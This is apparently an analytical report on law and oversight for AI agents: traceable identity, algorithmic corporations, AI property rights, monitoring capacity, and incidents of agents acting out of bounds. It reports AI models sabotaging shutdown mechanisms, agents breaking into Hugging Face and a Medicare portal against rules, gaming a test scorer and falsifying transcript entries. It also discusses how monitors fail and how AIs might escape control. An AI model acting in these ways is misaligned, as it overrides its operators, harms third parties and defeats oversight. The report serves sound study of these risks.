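The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from his Claude app to speed up his internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and works with a cluster of cheap Qwen agents that examine nearby access points. His Alexa coordinates with them and offers him the technical details, which he declines.

Three months later, two FBI agents visit him. His network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which an agent accessed with default passwords. That may be a felony. Claude investigates and reports that the Qwens consulted a crowd-sourced service called MeshBoost, and that an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the routing. The Qwens no longer exist, and nobody claims to own the agent that gave the approval.

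The story contains two problems of identity. One is thin identity, which means tying an AI's act to a human, much as banks' know-your-customer rules tie a payment to a person. A court can't consider whether the human was negligent until someone has made that connection. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist thin identity, because anyone who makes or uses AI agents is safer if the agents' acts are hard to trace.

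Thick identity groups AI processes that share a goal, and this grouping determines whether a penalty will deter them. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free, so the law has to punish both. The seventeen Claudes might share one goal, or each might care only about its own task.

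Researchers have a little evidence on how AI models treat their copies. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. But telling a model "you will never run again" also makes the prompt more dramatic, so the result is weak evidence about what the models count as themselves.

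### How an A-corp would work

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is meant to make counting unnecessary. Suppose the woman sets one up to do the buying for her building materials business. She registers as its owner and gives it $2 million. The registry assigns it a number and publishes the public half of a cryptographic key. If she sells her stake, the sale takes effect only when the registry records it.

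She then gives the private half of the key to an AI manager. An act legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a valid digital certificate made with that key, or with a more limited token that the manager has issued.

The manager issues tokens to other agents. One token lets an agent read stock levels but not spend money, while another lets an agent order up to $10,000 of stock at a time until the end of the year. The supplier's computer checks the certificate and the limits against the registry in a fraction of a second, and rejects an order for $12,000.

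An order for $6,000 worth of uncertified clamps goes through, and the scaffold collapses. The builder's lawyer traces the certificate to the token, the token to the A-corp, and the A-corp to the woman, without having to work out which AI processes took part. The A-corp can't argue that a stray agent exceeded its authority, because the law recognises no separate agents inside it. If a court awards the builder $1.5 million, he collects it from the A-corp's $2 million.

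This would settle most disputes about actual and apparent authority. But a token could require safety certificates for scaffolding only if someone had foreseen the need for them.

Arbel and colleagues make a harder claim, that the processes inside an A-corp will come to behave like a single agent. They start from the fact that an AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with other goals may lose everything, with no legal remedy. In their example, one Claude controls an A-corp and wants to book a flight to Istanbul. Another Claude wants to book a flight to Copenhagen and asks to help run the A-corp. The first can have the second research the price of a car to the airport, then check its work and extend its powers as trust grows.

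When an A-corp's manager misjudges, the agents inside it compete to spend its money on their conflicting goals. The A-corp runs out of funds, can't pay for computing power and stops operating. Over time, the A-corps still in business should be those whose agents work toward the same goals.

People might not use A-corps unless the law made them. Pedestrians can't choose whose AI injures them, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take significant public actions to work through an A-corp, and to require businesses to check those agents' certificates. A milder version would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

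### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein had already argued, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the law can't deter an AI that has nothing to lose. A company can switch off or retrain its AI for any reason, so an AI with goals its owner dislikes can already expect to be switched off or retrained. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Courts could then fine an AI or bar it from certain kinds of business, with small penalties for small offences.

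They use a simple model to show why this might also prevent violence. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units of value. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

Enforceable contracts allow repeated small trades, each worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. With strong enough discounting, however, no number of trades would suffice. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series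 is worth only 3,000 units, less than the gain from a surprise attack. Peace would then require larger trades or more patient traders.

Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

The trades also need humans to have something the AIs want to buy. Owners of capital could sell land or machines, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human labour. An AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because it has more valuable uses for the chips. An AI that is short of energy would have less reason to hire people, because they consume energy too. An owner who had sold her capital and had no useful skills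 would be protected by the peace without contributing to it.

The A-corp is a more cautious idea, because the AI manages property that legally belongs to an entity with a human owner. This arrangement is meant to give the AI something to lose without making it an owner.

### When no owner can be found

Some AI systems may have no owner to register. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. They also imagine a useful system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. It too keeps running after its owner dies, and nobody minds until the world changes and its decisions become harmful.

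Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the obvious solution of requiring every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor, because a sponsor can die or hide behind anonymous shell companies. Even a sponsor who can be found may deny having controlled or foreseen what the AI did. They would instead treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An AI could then be sued without being able to vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it was conscious.

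Supporters of this view cite maritime law as their main precedent. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or impossible to identify, so courts let the victim sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Supporters also draw on Roman law, which let a slave owner give a slave a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*, and limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. The modern equivalent would be to require every AI agent to have capital or insurance before it can do business.

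The comparison with ships is useful but incomplete, because a ship can't copy itself. An AI under sanction might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest traders abandon an indebted firm and open a "phoenix company" in its place. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts seize the AI's registered title, which would be its right to take part in the economy. This would work only if banks and other businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

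The woman's own death would be easier to deal with. Her shares would pass to her heirs, who would then own the A-corp, and an executor could find it by searching the registry for her name. The difficult cases would involve agents that nobody knew she had, or that she had set up to avoid being found.

### What company law already allows

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software could run a company with no human members. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will follow a program's decisions, and then resigns. The program is not a legal person, but it controls a company that is, and no member is left to overrule it. Many states dissolve an LLC that has no members, often after 90 days. Bayern looked for ways around this, such as two LLCs that own each other. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar,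 doubts that courts would read the statutes so generously.

Lynn LoPucki called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime and feared they would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp always has a known human owner, and that governments can shut unregistered agents out of large markets and deny them computing power. The second point depends on enforcement, since an agent could buy computing power in a country that doesn't check whether it is registered.

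Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The woman therefore couldn't put an AI on the board of a Delaware corporation, although human directors can delegate a great deal to one. Delaware's LLC law has no such rule. Wyoming and Tennessee go further and have statutes for organisations that govern themselves partly or wholly through software.

She could therefore build something close to an A-corp today by forming an LLC with herself as the only member and an agreement that only certified acts bind it. But a supplier who had never seen the agreement could still claim that an uncertified order had apparent authority. A legislature would have to pass a law to make the certificate decisive against outsiders.

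By contrast, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. Neither clearly rules out an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software running it. A bill Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer, because it would forbid AI systems to own property or serve as a company's director or officer. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI.

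### Whether an AI would care about the assets

Arbel and colleagues' argument that fines can influence AI agents doesn't depend on agents fearing them, as people do. An agent already changes its approach when a tool fails or a method takes too long, and they expect it to respond to a fine in the same way. This is a good answer to the objection that they treat software as human, but it doesn't show that agents will respond to a penalty that may arrive years later.

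An online simulation lets readers vary the legal consequences and watch how language models respond. But a model that avoids a fine described in its instructions may not avoid one that nobody mentioned. The agent that ordered the clamps may have run for ten minutes, and the builder might win a judgment in court two years later. Only the manager would last long enough to lose anything, so it would have to anticipate the danger and restrict the agent in advance.

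Selection is also slow to remove A-corps that risk rare disasters. Suppose that checking safety certificates costs an A-corp $10,000 a year, and that skipping the checks creates a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a ruinous accident. After ten years, about 95 per cent of the A-corps that skipped the checks would still be in business, and each would have saved $100,000. Competition would quickly remove an A-corp whose agents wasted money every week, but it would reward most of those that saved money by putting other people at risk.

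The deterrent effect of a fine also depends on whose goals the A-corp's money serves. If the agents want exactly what the woman wants, a fine deters them because it hurts her, and a court could achieve much the same by fining her. If they have other goals, the A-corp's assets help them only while she lets them spend the money, and she would have good reason to take it out as dividends and close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues concede this in a footnote. They suggest that an owner might rationally pay her AIs a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own ends. But a larger stake for the AIs would leave her less of the capital.

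The proposal works best between these extremes. An agent whose task is to keep a warehouse full needs its purchasing budget, even if it wants nothing for itself. It would therefore have a reason to protect the budget from lawsuits even when the woman wasn't watching. This makes a difference only if the agent pursues its task over months and recognizes that a careless purchase today could empty its account later.

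### Whether owners would use it as a shield

Arbel and colleagues would give owners of A-corps limited liability. They argue that if an owner couldn't have prevented a harm, making her pay for it won't prevent similar harm in future. A cap on her losses would also encourage her to use an A-corp instead of anonymous agents. The usual exceptions to limited liability would still apply, including one for an owner who had given the A-corp too little money. If these exceptions proved too narrow, legislatures could widen them or even abolish the cap.

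Owners might split a business into many A-corps so that each had few assets to lose. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, and note that AT&T hasn't broken itself into millions of subsidiaries. But in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued a man who allegedly owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that splitting the fleet this way was not enough to make him personally liable.

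The woman could do the same by giving each purchasing agent its own A-corp and $10,000. At present, someone who wins a judgment against the wholesaler can collect from everything it owns, including the warehouses. If the law treated a purchase as the act of a separate A-corp, a victim with no other claim against the wholesaler could collect only from what she had left in that A-corp.

The proposal sets no minimum capital. Trading partners may refuse to deal with an A-corp that looks too poor to pay damages, but a passer-by under the scaffold doesn't choose to deal with it at all. The compulsory capital or insurance that Leibo and colleagues suggest would help in such cases, but it would also make A-corps more expensive and so less appealing to the owners whom limited liability is meant to attract.

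### What it would do to human control

A misaligned AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave, and an A-corp would give it access to money and a lawful way to make more. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. Being able to profit lawfully would also make rebellion less tempting. Other A-corps that depended on trade would have reason to help suppress a rebel, much as Assadi expects AIs with property to defend everyone's property rights.

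The point about confiscation is persuasive as long as courts are stronger than the A-corp. The point about temptation doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns an AI that obeys the law only until it no longer needs to. Salib and Goldstein respond more directly. They would forbid AIs that own property to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

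Finally, Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up the gradual disempowerment of humans. They rely mainly on voters and governments to prevent this. Taxes on A-corps might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI has no obvious reason to prefer leisure to work. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it proved trustworthy. All these measures require governments to remain able and willing to use them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

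The A-corp would give full legal effect to a company that no human runs, though the woman would keep her title. Whoever holds the master key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues explain how an AI manager can cancel the tokens it has given other agents, but they say much less about how the woman could take the master key back from the manager. She could presumably close the A-corp and keep whatever was left. If she wanted the business to continue under a different manager, she would need her own key that could cancel the master key, and suppliers' and banks' computers would have to accept it.

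## Can owners know what their AI systems are doing?

The owner would use such a key only if she knew that something was wrong. One person can check only 480 of the 30,000 decisions her company's agents make each day. Renting twice as much computing power would let the company run twice as many agents, but it wouldn't give her more time to check their decisions. The company could hire more people to check, but covering every decision would take 63 of them, and it turned to agents largely to avoid employing so many.

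### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this shortage by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI models absorb more of what people know. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show. The measurability gap is the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check, and the verifiable share is the part of the agents' work that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen as computing power grows, so that the economy produces far more than anyone can vouch for.

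The two costs divide work into four kinds, and the building materials business might have all of them. Reordering bricks is cheap to automate and easy to check, because a clerk can count them on delivery. Choosing a supplier of clamps is just as cheap to automate, but nobody can be sure of the choice without testing the metal. Fitting a staircase is hard to automate but easy to check. Deciding which builders deserve credit in a bad year may be hard to automate and hard to check. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work like choosing the clamps, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They point out that people first adopted AI for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, where they could judge the result in seconds. They expect competition to push companies into using it for work that nobody can judge so quickly.

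A company may also save money by not checking what its AI system does. Suppose that checking an order takes $2.50 of a clerk's time and always reveals whether the order is harmful. One order in 10,000 is harmful and does $50,000 of damage, of which the company pays $10,000. A check then prevents $5 of damage on average but saves the company only $1, so the company won't check, even though it should. Catalini and colleagues call the damage that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they want liability rules that make companies bear more of it.

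They also expect good checkers to become rarer, because agents now place the routine orders that young buyers would have learned from. Senior buyers make themselves easier to replace whenever they write down what they know to train the agents.

The model is theoretical and may overstate the limit set by human time. People can often check a result without following the work that led to it. A laboratory could test a few clamps from each batch until they broke, without reading any agent's reasoning. Owners can also check a sample rather than everything, as auditors do.

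### How much a sample reveals

If a fraction *p* of acts is harmful and a reviewer examines *n* acts at random, the chance that she finds at least one harmful act is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose 1 act in 10,000 is harmful, or about three a day at the woman's company, and the reviewer recognises every harmful act she sees.

| Acts reviewed | Working days for one person | Chance of finding at least one harmful act |
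|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 63 | 95.0% |

A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance. If the reviewer examines 1,000 acts and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are harmful, which still allows almost 90 a day. Real reviewers also miss some harmful acts. If she recognises only half of those she sees, her chance of finding any in a sample of 1,000 drops from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent.

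Sampling is better at revealing faults than at preventing harm. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of a day's 30,000 decisions, most harmful orders will go through. But since the purchasing agents are copies of the same system, one bad order may reveal a fault that the company can correct in all of them.

She can do much better by reviewing the decisions most likely to be harmful. Suppose a screening program picks out the riskiest 5 per cent of the day's decisions, and these 1,500 include 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Of the 1,500, 1 in 625 is harmful. If she reviews 1,000 of them, her chance of finding at least one harmful decision rises from 9.5 to about 80 per cent, for the same two days' work.

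But she would never see the harmful acts that the program missed, so it makes sense to choose some reviews at random. If she spends 900 reviews on the risky decisions and 100 on a random sample of the rest, her chance of finding a harmful act on a given day falls only to 76 per cent. Over 250 working days, the random reviews have a 41 per cent chance of turning up a harmful act that the program misses.

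Targeting also requires someone to know in advance what makes an order risky. A program that ranked orders by price would probably have let through the $6,000 order for clamps, while one that flagged orders from new suppliers would have caught it.

### What happens to review when output grows

The best evidence on how people cope with more output comes from software companies. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before merging them into the main program. The system records who reviewed what.

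*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the 564 developers with enough data, the study compared each person's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for general trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to doubling its output in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing most of the pull requests.

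Human review did not keep up with output, which doubled. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. As a result, the number of changes per developer that no human reviewed rose roughly sixfold. The share that an automated system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment.

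But the company did not reverse or have to fix a larger share of its changes after merging. This is evidence against the fear that unchecked output must be bad, and it may mean that much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. It may also mean that fewer people were looking for faults, since a company reverses only the changes it knows are bad. He and colleagues warn that the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to adopt AI. They regard this company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, as an unusually favourable case.

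*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular public software projects. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share fell from about 50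 per cent in early 2024, before agents came into use, to below 30 per cent. Some of these people were therefore already working with little review before they used agents.

Developers have begun to choose which code changes to review closely, but most don't yet use AI to make that choice. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 25 per cent used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13 per cent to choose between pull requests. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, but the survey provides no evidence that it solves this problem.

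### Approving less and interrupting more

Users of coding agents also change how they supervise as they gain experience. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default at the time, a user had to approve each action. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one human message and the next.)

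Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving actions in advance. This is plausible, and it is how most people manage a trusted employee. However, interruptions are a rough measure of this oversight, because some have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, while in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

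People were also less involved in more complicated work. Anthropic looked at tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of those on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent of those on complex ones. It is harder to approve every step of a long job. The agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An owner can't rely on these questions alone, because an agent asks only when something prompts it to, and the agent that bought the clamps did not ask about certificates.

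These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations. The company judged only 0.8 per cent of the actions irreversible. That share will probably rise if agents do more buying and investing, since programmers can usually undo a change to code but a supplier may refuse to take back an order.

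### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had built the models, ran them on its own computers and kept very detailed records of what they did. Its technical report on the incident, published that August, describes what its staff knew and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
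|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an administrator-level break-in on an internal service and take the service offline. |
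| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain them. |
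| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face was the first to know about the break-in, while OpenAI was the first to know that its agents were misbehaving. No one connected the two until 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI discovered its own part in the break-in nine days after it began and 55 days after staff first saw agents break the rules. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see in early July how significant the agents' communication was.

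More reading alone would not have prevented this, because monitoring tools did raise alerts and people investigated them. After the June alert they let the test continue. In July they recognised a serious break-in, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing two days later. The information had to reach someone who understood what it meant and could stop the tests. An owner is usually further from the work than any of these people. OpenAI's outside investors presumably learned on 21 July, when the public did, what its agents had done.

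The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the program that scored their test. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible.

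The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious falsifications, which looked like trials of the method, but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated reasoning suggested that they meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not human readers. Still, a company that reads its agents' logs needs to know that the agents can't rewrite them.

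The investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse it, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. METR says the agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that they sometimes lied. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for the investigators to check properly.

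METR did not examine how well OpenAI had investigated or responded, so the dates in the table rest on OpenAI's own account. The case is also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure what the models could do. The woman's company would normally get its agents with those safeguards on, but it might see far less of what they did. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish at most thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, and a provider could give its customers the same reason for withholding such records.

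### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion took longer to discover. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

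OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only when it reviewed its records in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in November, that the company had noted the access internally by 12 August. The company emailed the agency's public mailbox on 10 September, and officials saw the message the next day. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. The agency passed the report to Australia's cyber security centre five days after the email arrived.

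For up to 55 of the 84 days between the access and the email, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first failure, but the second depended on when the company chose to disclose what it knew. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its procedures had not been good enough, according to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

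Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and that Albanese said investigators would look into why. Perhaps nobody would have found out if OpenAI had not gone back through its records. The Hugging Face case came to light partly because the victim noticed. An owner who waits for complaints will hear only about harm that someone else has detected and traced to her.

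### AI systems that check other AI systems

Optimists can point out that the evidence in these cases was there all along. A log can record all of an agent's messages, actions and stated reasoning, whereas a human buyer who accepts a bad supplier usually leaves no record of his phone calls or second thoughts. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote openly about how they might cheat. Three investigators reconstructed the main actions of about 1,200 agents in six days, which would be almost impossible for a conspiracy of 1,200 people. METR says it could not have done this in that time without AI assistants, even though the assistants made mistakes.

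AI systems can also read every entry, which would remove the need for sampling. Suppose a monitor reads all 30,000 of the company's daily decisions, catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would produce about 303 alerts a day, which one person could check in five hours, and on average they would include 2.7 of the 3 harmful decisions. If she instead read 303 random decisions a day, she would find a harmful one about once a month. The scheme depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, because if the monitor wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless decisions, she would face about 3,000 alerts a day and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would be real.

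A monitor can also apply a broader standard than a fixed rule about prices or suppliers. The director could have asked it to flag any order that a careful human buyer would question. The monitor might then have caught the uncertified clamps even though nobody had thought of certificates.

Anthropic already prefers automated checks to human approval for much ordinary use. In August 2026 it announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code for many customers. In this mode an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own tests. The result is plausible, since people who must approve hundreds of harmless actions stop reading them. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps for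 individuals and small teams.

OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company calls this experiment preliminary, and it used only records that people already knew contained dangerous actions. On 27 June a tool had raised an alert in time, but people decided to let the test continue.

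An AI system's stated reasoning may not match the real cause of its decision, and a monitor may share the faults of the system it monitors. Catalini and colleagues warn that checking AI with AI can therefore create false confidence. Suppose the company uses two monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful acts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent, or 7 or 8 of the 750 harmful acts in a working year of 250 days. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both miss 75. Monitors from different providers would probably share fewer mistakes, but providers train their models on much of the same text, so the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

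An owner who pays for good monitoring can reasonably expect to hear about the kinds of harm someone has thought to look for, such as theft or breaking into other companies' computers. She has much less reason to expect to hear about harm that looks like success, such as a sudden saving on scaffolding clamps. The purchasing agent would report the saving, and an honest monitor with no knowledge of scaffolding might confirm it.

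### Measurements that would settle the question

The simplest test is to plant mistakes. The director could have someone slip 100 fake harmful orders into the agents' work over several months, without telling the people or systems that check it, and cancel any that got through. If the checks caught 90, he could be fairly confident that they catch between about 83 and 95 per cent of orders like those. Someone other than the monitor's designers should invent the mistakes, or the test will contain only problems they had thought of.

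He should also record how long it takes someone who can stop the agents to learn of each planted mistake, and how long it takes the woman. OpenAI's delays of nine days in one case and up to 55 in the other are informative, but they probably understate the typical delay, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that hasn't been discovered. Planted mistakes don't have this problem, since the director knows about all of them.

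*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses the rate of human review as a proxy for human attention. A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, so understanding needs a separate test. An outsider could pick 50 of the agents' decisions at random, ask the director to explain each one, and compare his answers with the records. Researchers could test whether the records are truthful by changing one fact at a time, such as a supplier's price, and checking whether the agents' decisions change as their stated reasons imply.

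These tests would also show whether Catalini and colleagues are right that the gap must widen. A company could track how many minutes of human work it takes to check 1,000 agent decisions while catching the same share of faults. If AI tools halved that time whenever output doubled, the same staff could keep up indefinitely. If the time stayed the same, or if reviewers caught a smaller share of faults as agents took on longer tasks, owners would know less each year about what their companies do. He and colleagues measured how many changes received a human review, but not how many faults the reviewers missed, so even their unusually detailed records can't show whether the gap must widen.

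## Can owners redirect, stop or replace their AI systems?

Suppose an owner finds out that her company's AI purchasing agents are buying uncertified clamps. The company could change their instructions, stop them, or replace them with agents from another provider, but being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee that it can do the others. For example, it might be able to stop every agent within a second but be unable to open the next morning without them.

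### What each power needs

The director can redirect the agents by adding a line to their instructions that forbids buying scaffolding parts without a safety certificate. The line must reach every agent that places orders, including any in the middle of a negotiation. He also has to check for side effects, because the agents might start demanding certificates for materials that don't need them, such as sand. He can test the new instruction by rerunning last month's orders without spending any money and comparing the results with what the agents actually bought. If they reject the clamps and little else changes, the correction has probably worked. But some faults may persist under any instruction because they come from the model's training, which only the provider can change.

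An owner can stop AI agents more safely by cancelling their credentials than by telling them to stop. Credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that let the agents use the company's accounts. In Palisade Research's experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism they could reach. An agent without credentials can still write orders, but suppliers and banks will reject them. The company needs a complete list of the credentials and a way to cancel them all at once. Credentials that expire every night unless someone renews them are safer still, because a forgotten agent then loses its access automatically.

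Spending limits cap what the agents can lose before anyone stops them, but only if the limits apply to the agents' combined spending. If 100 purchasing agents may each spend up to $10,000 per order, and each places ten orders an hour, they could spend $10 million in an hour without breaking the limit. At that rate, a combined cap of $200,000 a day would stop them in a little over a minute.

Replacing an AI system takes more preparation than redirecting or stopping it. The new agents need the supplier records, the price histories and any exceptions the old ones have learned, such as a customer who always pays, but late. If the old provider stores all this in a form that no other system can read, the company has to start again. Until the new agents are working, the company needs a fallback, which might be four employees with telephones, a list of approved suppliers and last week's prices.

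### Knight Capital and the trading rules

Automated trading is the longest-running example of machines spending money faster than people can follow. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, explained how in an order the next year. A technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and incoming orders activated it. Power Peg no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

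Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the engineers tried to repair the system while it was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off Power Peg there as well. They would have done better to disconnect the system from the market before looking for the cause. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but no automatic control enforced it.

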